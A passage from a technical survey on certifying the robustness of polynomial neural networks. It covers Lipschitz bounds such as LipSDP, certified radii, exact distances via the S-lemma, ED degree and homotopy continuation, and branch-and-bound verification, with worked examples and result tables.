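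The theorem concerns growth with n and does not specify its constant. If the constant is 1, the ratio between the two bounds is only 2.7 for n = 784 and q = 4. The theorem also does not apply to LiPopt, which works on a cube. On the cube, linear programs give tighter bounds than Shor's relaxation for the pruned digit classifier and the two-variable form above. Linear programs therefore remain reasonable for ℓ∞ distance and sparse networks, but sums of squares are the better choice for Euclidean distance.

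### Why LipSDP and ECLipsE gain little on squaring

LipSDP, introduced by Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019, is a semidefinite method that needs much smaller matrices than Lasserre's hierarchy. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, it gives the tightest bounds of any method with polynomial-time guarantees, although it scales poorly to deep and wide networks. *ECLipsE* (2024) splits LipSDP's large matrix condition into one small condition per layer and so computes comparable estimates much faster.

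Both methods compare two inputs and use only the range of each unit's slope. Suppose the slopes of an activation lie between α and β. If a unit's input changes by a and its output by b, then

(b − αa)(b − βa) ≤ 0.

For one hidden layer with input weights A and output weights P, LipSDP looks for a small ρ and nonnegative multipliers τ_h, one per hidden unit, such that

‖Pb‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² + Σ τ_h(b_h − αa_h)(b_h − βa_h)

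for every input change Δx and every vector b, where a = AΔx. The sum is never positive for changes that can actually occur, so the output changes by at most √ρ·‖Δx‖.

Multiplying out the brackets gives only one term that links a unit's input change to its output change, −(α+β)ab. This term vanishes for squaring units without biases, so only the scaling of the units is left to optimize.

For the squaring layer with three unit rows at 120 degrees, for example, the slopes lie between −2 and 2 on the unit disc and the best ρ is 4 × 1.5 = 6, so LipSDP gives √6 ≈ 2.45. This is the same as the simple bound 2σr, where σ is the largest singular value and r is the length of the longest row. The true constant is 2.12. Sum-of-squares certification gives this value immediately, because the squared length of the layer's output is (9/8)‖x‖⁴.

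*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) obtains faster bounds with a loop transformation that also illustrates the problem. The method subtracts the average slope (α+β)/2 from each activation, moves it into the linear part of the network, and bounds the remainder separately. For a ReLU unit, the remainder has slopes between −½ and ½ instead of between 0 and 1. A squaring unit without a bias has an average slope of 0, so the transformation leaves it unchanged.

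Biases can let the method lower the bound, but the result can still be well above the true constant. Let f(x) = (x+3)² − (x+2)² for x between −1 and 1. The slopes of the two squares lie between 4 and 8 and between 2 and 6, so adding the largest slopes gives a bound of 14. The method moves the average slopes, 6 and 4, into the linear part. This leaves 2x plus two remainders with slopes of at most 2 in absolute value, for a bound of 6. No method that treats the two slopes as independent can do better, because their difference could then be as large as 8 − 2 = 6. But both slopes depend on the same x, and multiplying out gives f(x) = 2x + 5, whose Lipschitz constant is 2.

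LipSDP does gain something on squaring layers if we give each unit its own slope range. On the unit ball, the slope of unit h is at most twice the length of its row a_h. If T is the diagonal matrix of row lengths, the best bound becomes

L ≤ 2‖TA‖.

The bound 2‖TA‖ is never worse than 2σr and can be much better. Suppose a layer has one row (2, 0) and 64 rows (0, ½). Then σ = 4 and r = 2, so 2σr = 16, while 2‖TA‖ = 8, which is the exact constant. Computing 2‖TA‖ requires only one singular value and no semidefinite solver.

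*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives the same expression while bounding how fast a layer's Jacobian can change. The derivative of t² is 2t, so the Jacobian of a squaring layer is linear in x. Measured in the Frobenius norm, the maximum rate at which this Jacobian can change is exactly 2‖TA‖. Without biases, the Jacobian is zero at the origin, so 2‖TA‖ also bounds its norm on the unit ball. The bound is loose because it uses the Frobenius norm instead of the operator norm.

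LipSDP needs a bound on the input to every squaring unit before it can start, because the unit's slope has no finite range otherwise. In later layers, these input bounds are computed from the bounds on earlier layers, and any slack in them roughly squares at each layer.

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024), for example, extends LipSDP to other activations by finding new quadratic inequalities for them. Squaring satisfies an exact quadratic relation, y = z², between a unit's input z and output y, but LipSDP works only with changes in these values. Adding the values themselves as variables leads back to the polynomial program and its much larger matrices.

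## What does a robustness certificate computed from the weights alone guarantee?

Suppose the predicted class's score exceeds another class's by a margin m, and this difference in scores has Lipschitz constant L on some set of inputs. No perturbation shorter than m/L can make the other class score higher, as long as the perturbed input stays in the set. L is computed only once, from the weights, but the margin depends on the input, so each certificate also takes one run of the network.

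### From the constant to a radius

Let y be the class with the highest score at x, and let g_j = f_y − f_j be its margin over class j. If g_j has Lipschitz constant L_j, moving the input by a distance r lowers g_j by at most L_j·r, so class y still scores higher than class j while r is less than g_j(x)/L_j. The certified radius is the smallest of these ratios over all the other classes.

For a classifier with one bilinear layer and no biases, L_j comes from an eigenvalue. For deeper networks we may have only a bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. The lead g_j is the inner product of the scores with a vector that has 1 in place y, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so L_j ≤ √2·L, and the radius is m/(√2·L), where m is the lead over the runner-up. Brau and colleagues state the rule for every ℓ_p distance, with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2. For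 ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because the winning score can fall by L·r while another rises by the same amount.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, around one photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph itself and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph.

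The certificate proves that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network confidently mistakes a shirt for a coat, that wrong prediction may also have a certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. We can't compute this from the weights alone. L determines how large a margin an input needs, but we need data to find out how many inputs have that margin.

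### Staying inside the ball

A polynomial network's Lipschitz constant L holds only on a stated set, so m/L can overstate the safe radius. For example, let the lead be g(x) = 1 − x², which has constant 0.2 on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. At x = 0 the margin m is 1, so m/L is 5, but the prediction changes at x = 1. The constant guarantees the prediction only within 0.1 of x = 0, where the interval ends.

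In general, the certified radius is the smaller of m/L and the distance from x to the edge of the set. But if the set is the cube of all allowed pixel values, the radius m/L holds for all valid images, because they all lie in the cube.

Networks without biases are another exception, at least in Euclidean distance. If g is homogeneous and g(p) = 0, then g is zero on the whole line through p and the origin. The boundary point closest to x is therefore the foot of the perpendicular from x to such a line. This point is no farther from the origin than x is, so the straight path from x to it stays in the ball of radius ‖x‖. We therefore don't need to check the distance to the edge, and we can use the smaller constant that holds on that ball.

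### A worked example

Suppose a classifier on the unit ball has two scores, 3x₁² and x₂². At the input (0.6, 0.2), the scores are 1.08 and 0.04, so the first class leads by 1.04.

The lead is g = 3x₁² − x₂². Its gradient (6x₁, −2x₂) has length at most 6 on the unit ball, which gives a certified radius of 1.04/6 = 0.173. The certificate is valid because the input is 0.37 from the edge of the ball, which is more than this radius. The vector of both scores also has Lipschitz constant 6, so a certificate based on the whole output has a radius √2 times smaller, or 0.123.

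The input has length 0.632, and on the ball of that radius the Lipschitz constant of g is only 3.79. Using this constant raises the certified radius to 0.274, and the only extra computation is the input's length.

A local bound uses the gradient at the input, which is (3.6, −0.4) and has length 3.62. Since g is quadratic, moving by a vector v changes it by exactly

3.6v₁ − 0.4v₂ + 3v₁² − v₂².

If v has length r, the new lead is at least 1.04 − 3.62r − r², which stays positive until r = 0.267. This bound holds for all v, so v does not have to be restricted to a ball.

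The exact distance to the boundary is easy to find here because g is zero on the lines x₂ = ±√3·x₁. The nearest boundary point is (0.237, 0.410), which is 0.420 away.

| Method | Certified radius at (0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|
| Constant of the whole output on the unit ball, times √2 | 0.123 |
| Constant of the score difference on the unit ball | 0.173 |
| Local Lipschitz constant on a disc around the input | 0.213 |
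| Gradient at the input plus a bound on the curvature | 0.267 |
| Constant of the score difference on the ball of radius ‖x‖ | 0.274 |
| Exact distance to the boundary | 0.420 |

A larger disc raises the local Lipschitz constant L, which lowers m/L. The certified radius also can't exceed the disc's radius, so the best disc is the one whose radius equals m/L. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such local constants for ordinary networks. In its tests, the average certified radius was 6.14 times the one from a trivial global bound.

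If we replaced the constant 6 with a bound of 60, the certified radius would fall from 0.173 to 0.0173. An engineer who needed a radius of 0.1 would get no certificate, even though no input within 0.42 changes the prediction. A failed certificate may only mean that the bound is loose, so it is not evidence that an input is fragile. For example, the crude product bound for the clique network on 101 vertices was 142 times too high.

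### High degrees make global certificates weak

Even the exact global constant gives small radii when the degree is high. Suppose the lead g is homogeneous of degree d, and let M be its largest absolute value on a ball of radius R. At the point where |g| equals M, moving straight towards the origin changes g at a rate of dM/R. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least dM/R. No margin exceeds M, so the certified radius m/L is at most

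R/d.

This holds in every norm. For three squaring layers the limit is R/8.

The limit is much lower for short inputs. If x has length R/2 and d = 8, its margin is at most M/256, so the certified radius is at most R/2048. In Euclidean distance, we can recover most of the loss by using the constant on the ball of radius ‖x‖, which raises the limit to R/16.

The true distance to the boundary can be much larger than R/d. For example, with one input and g(x) = x⁷ on the interval from −1 to 1, the point x = 1 is at distance 1 from the boundary, but the Lipschitz constant of 7 gives a certified radius of only 1/7.

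### Zhu and colleagues' experiments

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues used their product bounds to train more robust polynomial networks. Every ten training steps, they projected each weight matrix to keep its ℓ∞ norm within a fixed limit. They then attacked the trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale clothing images in ten classes.

One attack changes every pixel by 0.1 in a single step, in the direction that increases the network's error fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. The table gives the accuracy of a CCP model of degree 4.

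| Test images | No limit on the norms | Limited norms |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Single step of 0.1 | 12.9% | 46.4% |
| PGD, at most 0.1 | 5.6% | 49.6% |
| PGD, at most 0.3 | 0.2% | 29.0% |

Limiting the norms did not reduce accuracy on unchanged images and helped much more than the alternatives. Under PGD with a limit of 0.1, accuracy was 12.2% with a penalty on the Jacobian and 5.0% with ordinary weight decay. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, where accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 6.0% to 15.1%.

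These are accuracies under attack, and the main results include no certified accuracy. An attack that finds no harmful perturbation might have missed one, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

The table shows that PGD missed some harmful perturbations. Both attacks can change each pixel by up to 0.1, but the network with limited norms was about 46.4% accurate against the single step and 49.6% accurate against PGD's 20 smaller steps. Its true robust accuracy at that distance is therefore at most about 46.4%.

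The product bound of Zhu and colleagues could not have certified much at distances of 0.1 or 0.3. For a CCP model of degree k, they bound the Lipschitz constant by kΠ, where Π is the product of all the norms in the model. But Π also bounds the absolute value of every score on the cube, so no margin m exceeds 2Π, and the certified radius m/(2kΠ) is at most 1/k. For the degree-4 model that is 0.25, so the bound can't certify any image against changes of 0.3. At 0.1, an image would need a margin of at least 40% of the largest that the norms allow.

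Zhu and colleagues also trained a degree-10 model, for which the limit is 0.1. It classified 47.9% of the images correctly under PGD at that distance, but the product bound could certify an image at 0.1 only if the image had the largest possible margin.

### How smooth can a polynomial be if it fits its data?

Training can try to enlarge the margins without raising the Lipschitz constant, but polynomials of a fixed degree can do this only up to a point. The result of Bubeck and colleagues on fitting random labels with quadratic forms has a counterpart for every degree d. If a homogeneous polynomial fits n random labels of +1 or −1 at random points on the unit sphere in D dimensions, then with high probability its tensor T has spectral norm

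‖T‖ ≥ c·√(n/D^(d−1)),

where c depends only on the degree.

The proof compares T with the tensor Ω of the polynomial Σ y_i(x_i·x)^d, where x_i are the points and y_i their labels. The inner product of T and Ω is the sum of y_i times the fitted polynomial's value at x_i, which equals n because the polynomial fits every label. The inner product of any two tensors of this size is at most D^(d−1) times the product of their norms, so n ≤ D^(d−1)·‖T‖·‖Ω‖. When the labels are random, the terms of Ω largely cancel, and its norm is at most of the order √(n/D^(d−1)). Dividing n by D^(d−1)·‖Ω‖ then gives the lower bound on ‖T‖.

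On the unit ball, the Lipschitz constant is d·‖T‖ and the margin at every training point is 1, so the certified radius at those points is 1/(d·‖T‖). The theorem's upper limit on this radius therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Bubeck and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order on the Lipschitz constant for polynomials that also have lower-degree terms, so adding biases doesn't remove the limit.

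Any polynomial that equals 1 or −1 at a unit vector has ‖T‖ ≥ 1, so the theorem improves on this bound only when n is larger than D^(d−1). For a quadratic in 784 pixels with 60,000 labels, √(n/D^(d−1)) is 8.7. For a cubic, D² is 614,656, so 60,000 labels are too few for the theorem to give an improvement.

Bubeck and colleagues show that 2^d·D^(d−1) hidden units that each raise a linear function to the power d can represent every homogeneous polynomial of degree d, so a wider layer of such units can't compute anything new. By contrast, a ReLU network with one hidden unit per data point can fit the same random labels with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 on the sphere, because each unit responds only near its own point and random points in high dimensions are far apart. A polynomial of higher degree can avoid the theorem's restriction, but raising the degree lowers the R/d limit on global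 certificates.

As with quadratic forms, the theorem sets no limit for real labels. It also concerns the largest slope anywhere in the ball, so the training points may be farther from the decision boundary than the global Lipschitz constant guarantees.

### Certified training of ordinary networks

For ordinary networks, certified training by Lipschitz bounds now works at large scale, though the certified distances are still small. The main idea is to choose layers for which the product bound is tight. Orthogonal matrices preserve all distances, so a product of them has Lipschitz constant exactly 1. If the activation layers also never increase distances, the whole network has constant at most 1, and an image with margin m has certified radius m/√2. Training then only has to produce large margins, for instance by penalizing training images whose margin is below √2 times the desired radius.

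*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters. Earlier methods converted unconstrained weights to orthogonal matrices at every step, or penalized the Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly and approximates the matrix exponential that keeps them orthogonal. To combine neighboring parts of an image, it shifts some features by one position, which also preserves distances.

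| Data | Euclidean distance | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 0.141 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 0.424 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best earlier Lipschitz-based result in the comparison was 14.2% at distance 1. At distance 0.141, the best such result was 40.7%, from a much smaller network that also trained on generated images.

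A distance of 0.141 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each one by 0.0025, about two-thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The certificate also covers attacks that concentrate the whole distance on one pixel.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) enforces a global Lipschitz constant with semidefinite constraints, which it splits into smaller random pieces to save memory. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) recasts training small ReLU networks with a Lipschitz penalty as a convex problem. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) certifies networks that label every pixel of an image.

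Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Most attempts to make attention Lipschitz replace its product of two functions of the input, but polynomial networks are built from such products.

### When the certifier itself is wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is faulty. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in an earlier certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues. In one test they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those of the next. This leaves the function essentially unchanged, but the earlier certifier then computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correct and robust at distance 1.58.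 Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

The fault came from a small number that the program added to avoid dividing by zero. Even without such bugs, power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, is unsafe for certificates. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, and its estimates approach the norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

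Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which replaces the matrix M with MᵀM several times, takes the Frobenius norm of the result, and undoes the squaring with repeated square roots. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping at any step gives a valid upper bound. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it never certifies an output that isn't robust. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms.

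| Data | Euclidean distance | Accuracy on unchanged images | Verified certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% |

Computing the constants took 17 minutes for the digits and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, and each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. For the digits, the certifier proved that 95.74% of the predictions, correct or not, were robust. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% were robust. Bounds this close were possible because training kept the Lipschitz constants small.

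The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but in practice networks round their results. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains in low precision to save time, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the computation.

### What exists for polynomial networks

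As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Lipschitz-based certified accuracy for a polynomial network. The training method of Zhu and colleagues comes closest. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) certifies polynomial networks, but one input at a time and using bounds on second derivatives.

The method for ordinary networks doesn't carry over directly to stacks of quadratic layers. If a quadratic layer without biases has Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit ball, its longest output there has length ½. After three such layers, the output has length at most 1/128. Rescaling each layer so that its longest output has length 1 raises its Lipschitz constant to 2, so the product bound for three layers is 8.

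Adding a linear term to each layer reduces the shrinkage. If a layer computes (1−a)x + q(x), where q is quadratic with Lipschitz constant a on the unit ball, then the layer's Lipschitz constant there is at most 1 and its outputs have length at most 1 − a/2. To keep the signal from shrinking over many layers, a must be small, which makes every layer nearly linear.

A classifier with a single bilinear layer avoids this problem, and the methods for certifying it already exist. Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the largest absolute eigenvalue of a score difference's coefficient matrix. For 3x₁² − x₂², where that eigenvalue is 3, the bound is 3.162 at the start, 3.009 after one step and 3.00006 after two. Tobler and colleagues compute a separate constant for each pair of classes, as a bilinear classifier would need. Their program certifies an output without using the input, so a version for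 bilinear layers would also need to check the input's length.

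## Can a polynomial network be certified without a Lipschitz constant?

Yes, we can certify a classifier with one bilinear layer by computing the exact Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary, which takes polynomial time. Computing this distance is NP-hard for higher degrees, but researchers have done it for small networks with eight inputs. They have also certified low-degree image classifiers against very small changes to each pixel.

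These methods work on one input at a time. They either compute the distance from the input to the nearest point where the predicted class ties with another class, or find the predicted class's smallest lead over the other classes within a given distance of the input and check that it is positive.

### The nearest point on a quadric

With more than two classes, a point where the predicted class ties with class j lies on the decision boundary only if no third class scores higher there. Alexandr and colleagues prove that we can ignore this condition, compute the distance from the input to the nearest tie with each other class, and take the smallest. If a third class outscored the predicted class at the closest of these ties, the two would already have tied somewhere on the straight line from the input to that point, and that earlier tie would be closer.

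For a bilinear layer, the lead over another class is g(x) = xᵀAx + b·x + c. The set where g = 0 is a quadric, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola. Let p be the input we want to certify. At the nearest point x on the quadric, the line from p to x is perpendicular to the quadric, so p − x = λ∇g(x) for some number λ. Since ∇g(x) = 2Ax + b, this gives

(I + 2λA)x = p − λb.

In the eigenvector basis of A, the i-th entry of x is (p_i − λb_i)/(1 + 2λσ_i), where σ_i is the i-th eigenvalue. Substituting these entries into g(x) = 0 leaves one equation in which only λ is unknown.

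For the lead 3x₁² − x₂² at the input (0.6, 0.2), the best Lipschitz certificate had a radius of 0.274. Here x₁ = 0.6/(1+6λ) and x₂ = 0.2/(1−2λ), and setting the lead to zero gives two solutions. With λ = 0.256, x is (0.237, 0.410), at distance 0.420. With λ = 1.411, x is (0.063, −0.110), at distance 0.620. The exact radius is the smaller distance, 0.420.

With n inputs there can be about 2n solutions, but we need only the λ that gives the nearest point. For that λ, I + 2λA has no negative eigenvalues, which in the example means λ ≤ ½. As λ increases from 0 through this range, the lead at the corresponding x never rises, so bisection finds the solution. If p has no component along the eigenvector for A's most negative eigenvalue, there may be no solution inside the range, and λ is then the upper end of the range. For example, at the input (0.6, 0), λ = ½ and the nearest points are (0.15, ±0.26),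 at distance 0.520.

### The S-lemma

The restriction on λ comes from a theorem called the S-lemma, which *Trust--Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) attributes to Yakubovich. For our problem, the lemma says that g is nonnegative throughout the ball of radius r around p exactly when some number τ ≥ 0 satisfies

g(x) + τ(‖x − p‖² − r²) ≥ 0 for every x.

Any such τ is a proof of robustness, because the second term is never positive inside the ball, so g can't be negative there. The substance of the lemma is the converse, that a suitable τ exists whenever g is nonnegative in the ball. In the example we can take τ = 2:

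3x₁² − x₂² = 5(x₁ − 0.24)² + (x₂ − 0.4)² + 2(0.176 − ‖x − p‖²).

The right side is nonnegative whenever x is within √0.176 ≈ 0.4195 of p. The exact distance is 0.4196, so this one line of algebra certifies almost the whole radius.

A quadratic in n variables is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix with n + 1 rows has no negative eigenvalues. We can therefore find the largest r by solving a small semidefinite program, the lowest level of the sum-of-squares hierarchy. *Exact SDP relaxations of quadratically constrained quadratic programs with forest structures* (2020) notes that this relaxation is always exact under Slater's condition, which here requires only that the other class scores strictly higher at some input.

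Faster algorithms also exist. Minimizing a quadratic over a ball is called the trust-region problem, and *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (2014) solves it approximately in about the time it takes to compute one largest eigenvalue, up to logarithmic factors. Under a regularity condition, Jiang and Li (2018), in *A linear-time algorithm for generalized trust region subproblems*, extend this to minimizing one quadratic subject to a constraint on another, which includes our distance problem. An approximate answer is enough for a certificate, since any τ that passes the eigenvalue test is a valid proof.

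The eigenvectors of A depend only on the weights, so for ten classes we can compute them once for each of the 45 pairs. For each new 28-by-28 image, we then change coordinates nine times and solve nine equations in one unknown. Each change of coordinates takes about 615,000 multiplications, for a total of about 5.5 million. This is far more work than dividing nine margins by nine Lipschitz constants, but it gives the exact radius, and a laptop can do it in well under a second.

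The S-lemma does not extend to pixel-by-pixel distances, because these impose a separate constraint on every pixel. *Trust--Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* quotes an approximate S-lemma by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos for several constraints. If each of n pixels can change by at most ε, their result implies that a semidefinite program overestimates the largest possible drop in the lead by a factor of at most 2 ln(6(n+1)), which is about 17 for 784 pixels.

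### Counting the candidates

The exact Euclidean distance is NP-hard to compute once the lead is cubic. Suppose one class always scores 1 and the other scores f(x), a homogeneous cubic whose largest value on the unit sphere is M. The nearest point to the origin where f reaches 1 is at distance M^(−1/3), so the exact distance determines M. For Nesterov's cubic, which is built from a graph, M determines the size of the graph's largest clique. The distance is 1.732 when the graph is a single edge and 1.651 when it is a triangle.

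Alexandr and colleagues measure the difficulty by counting critical points, which are the boundary points where the line to the input is perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest point is one of them if the boundary is smooth there. The Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, is the number of critical points for a typical input, including those with complex coordinates. A circle has ED degree 2 because its critical points are the nearest and farthest points. The ED degree is 3 for a parabola and 4 for an ellipse or a hyperbola.

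The small network from the first section, with two inputs and two squaring units, has a hyperbola as its boundary. At the input (−2, 0), the second class leads by 20. The critical points are at distances 1.227, 1.265 (counted twice) and 1.964, so the exact radius is 1.227. The point at distance 1.964 is the nearest one on the other branch, so a local search confined to that branch would return too large a radius and the certificate would be false.

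For a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h units, activation t^d and typical weights, the ED degree is

d · Σ (d−1)^i, summed over i from 0 to m − 1, where m = min(n, h).

If h is smaller than n, the scores depend on only h directions in the input space. The nearest boundary point then matches the input in all the other directions, so only the smaller of h and n matters. For squaring units, the sum is 2m.

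A quadratic lead can have fewer critical points if its matrix A has repeated or zero eigenvalues. Without biases, it has 2r − 2, where r is the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues. In the example above, r = 2 and there were two critical points. If we keep ten eigenvectors per digit in a bilinear classifier, the difference between two scores has rank at most 20, so it has at most 38 critical points.

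For deeper networks, let D = d^s be the total degree after s hidden layers. If every hidden layer has at least n units, the ED degree for typical weights is

D · Σ (D−1)^i, summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

Narrow layers reduce the ED degree. If the first hidden layer has at least n units and every later hidden layer has one, the network computes a one-variable polynomial of some P(x). The boundary then consists of separate surfaces on which P is constant, and its ED degree is D·Σ(d−1)^i. For two inputs and three squaring layers with widths 2, 1 and 1, this gives 16, compared with 64 for a typical curve of degree 8. No general formula is known for widths in between, but Alexandr and colleagues computed several cases numerically.

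| Inputs | Widths of hidden layers | Activation | ED degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | t³ | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | t³ | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | t³ | 45 |
| 784 | 100 | t² | 200 |
| 784 | 100 | t³ | 3.8 × 10³⁰ |
| 3 | 3, 2 | t² | 36 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | t² | 328 |
| 784 | 784, 784, 784 | t² | about 10⁶⁶³ |

Most of these critical points are complex, and only a real one can be the nearest point. For an infinitely wide shallow network with random weights and a fixed number of inputs n, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the expected number of real critical points grows no faster than d^(n/2), whereas the ED degree grows like d^n. The smaller number of real points doesn't help their algorithm much, because the algorithm has to find the complex points too.

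### Certifying by homotopy continuation

The algorithm solves n + 1 equations, g(x) = 0 and x − p + λ∇g(x) = 0, for x and λ. It starts from a simpler system G whose solutions are known and gradually deforms it into the target system F:

γ(1−t)G + tF = 0, with t going from 0 to 1.

For example, x³ − 1 = 0, whose three roots are easy to write down, deforms into x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, whose roots are 2 and 1 ± √3i. The constant γ is a random complex number, which with probability 1 keeps the solution paths from colliding. At each step the algorithm predicts where a solution will move and corrects the prediction with Newton's method. At t = 1 it discards the non-real solutions and keeps the real one nearest to p. It repeats this for every other class and certifies the input if the smallest distance from p exceeds the required radius.

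Alexandr and colleagues tested the algorithm on two-class networks with eight inputs and one hidden layer of six or ten units. They planted adversarial examples by training each network to misclassify certain points just inside a radius of 0.2 or 0.5. The algorithm found a counterexample for each of the 80 inputs with planted examples. Of another 80 inputs without planted examples, it certified 46 and found counterexamples for the rest. The labels were random, so these results are weak evidence about robustness on real data.

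Each input took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds with squaring units and 4 to 6 seconds with cubing units. Cubic networks with six hidden units took slightly longer than those with ten, although their ED degree is lower (189 versus 765), so the ED degree doesn't predict running time by itself. But the method would be hopeless for a cubic network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, because its ED degree is so large that even a perfect solver would have to find 3.8 × 10³⁰ solutions.

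The method guarantees a correct radius only if the solver finds every solution, because a missed solution might be the nearest. When Alexandr and colleagues counted critical points for attention modules, they found that following as many paths as a generic cubic needs was numerically unstable and lost valid solutions. They instead started from one known solution and varied the weights and the input around closed loops, which turns it into other solutions. They stop when the number of solutions found stops growing, a heuristic that doesn't guarantee they have found them all.

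### Cubic attention

The modules in those experiments use "lightning self-attention", which leaves out the usual softmax. If the columns of X are the tokens, the module computes VX(XᵀAX), so its outputs are cubic polynomials in the entries of X. A linear layer then turns these outputs into two scores.

| Entries of X | ED degree of a generic cubic | Largest ED degree found for attention |
|---|---|---|
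| 4 | 45 | 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 479 |
| 9 | 1,533 | 895 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 1,155 |

Low-rank weights reduce the ED degree much further. With a single token, a rank-one A and one output feature, it is 12 for every token size of two or more features, because the boundary depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. The ED degree also depends on the shape of X. When A had rank 2 and the output had two features, the ED degree was 117 when the ten entries of X formed five tokens of two features, and 481 when they formed two tokens of five features.

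These results suggest that the structure of attention makes exact certification easier than the degree alone implies. However, ten inputs are still very few, and a language model's attention includes a softmax, so its decision boundary isn't given by a polynomial.

### Branch and bound for image classifiers

In 2022, Abad Rocamora and colleagues published what they describe as the first verification algorithm for polynomial networks. It looks for the smallest lead g in the box of images whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε. An attack gives an upper bound on this minimum, and it finds an adversarial example if it makes the lead zero or negative. If a lower bound on the minimum is positive, the image is certified. If neither happens, the algorithm splits the box in half along its widest side and tries again on each half.

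Interval arithmetic gives the simplest lower bound by passing the range of every value through the network. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats values that depend on the same input as independent. For z(1−z) with z between 0.4 and 0.6, both factors range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the interval lower bound is 0.16, while the true minimum is 0.24.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead add a term that makes g convex. If pixel i ranges from l_i to u_i, they minimize

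g(z) + α Σ (z_i − l_i)(z_i − u_i).

Inside the box, every product in the sum is zero or negative, so the expression's minimum is a lower bound on g. If α is at least minus half the smallest eigenvalue that g's matrix of second derivatives takes in the box, the expression is convex and gradient descent can find its minimum. For z(1−z), the second derivative is −2, so α = 1 is enough. The expression then equals 0.24 for every z, which is the exact minimum of z(1−z) in the box.

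With n pixels, the added term lowers the bound by at most αnε². For 784 pixels that is 0.18α at ε = 0.015 but 71α at ε = 0.3, so the method works best for small changes. Splitting reduces the error slowly when there are many pixels, because halving one pixel's range removes only three quarters of that pixel's share.

To choose α, the algorithm bounds the second derivatives with interval arithmetic and finds the largest absolute eigenvalue of a matrix built from those bounds. For a 96-by-96 color photograph, this matrix has 27,648 rows. The algorithm never stores it, because it can compute matrix-vector products directly from the network's factored form. It estimates the eigenvalue by power iteration, so a strict proof would need an upper bound instead, though α usually has enough margin to cover a small error.

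For quadratic networks with 16 hidden units, the algorithm matched the results of Gurobi, a commercial solver that can minimize quadratics exactly, on CIFAR-10. With ε = 1/255, one step of brightness, both certified 277 of the 460 correctly classified images and found adversarial examples for the other 183. The algorithm took 1 second per image and Gurobi took 250. On STL10, a dataset of 96-by-96 photographs, Gurobi ran out of memory.

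They also tested convolutional networks of degree 2 and 4. The table compares their method with interval bounds and with DeepT-Fast, which was designed for transformers and tracks some of the dependence between values. The second-to-last column gives the share of images that were classified correctly and not shown to be vulnerable, which is the most any method could certify.

| Data and degree | ε | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | Branch and bound | Upper limit | Seconds per image |
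|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 | 0.015 | 0% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 50 |
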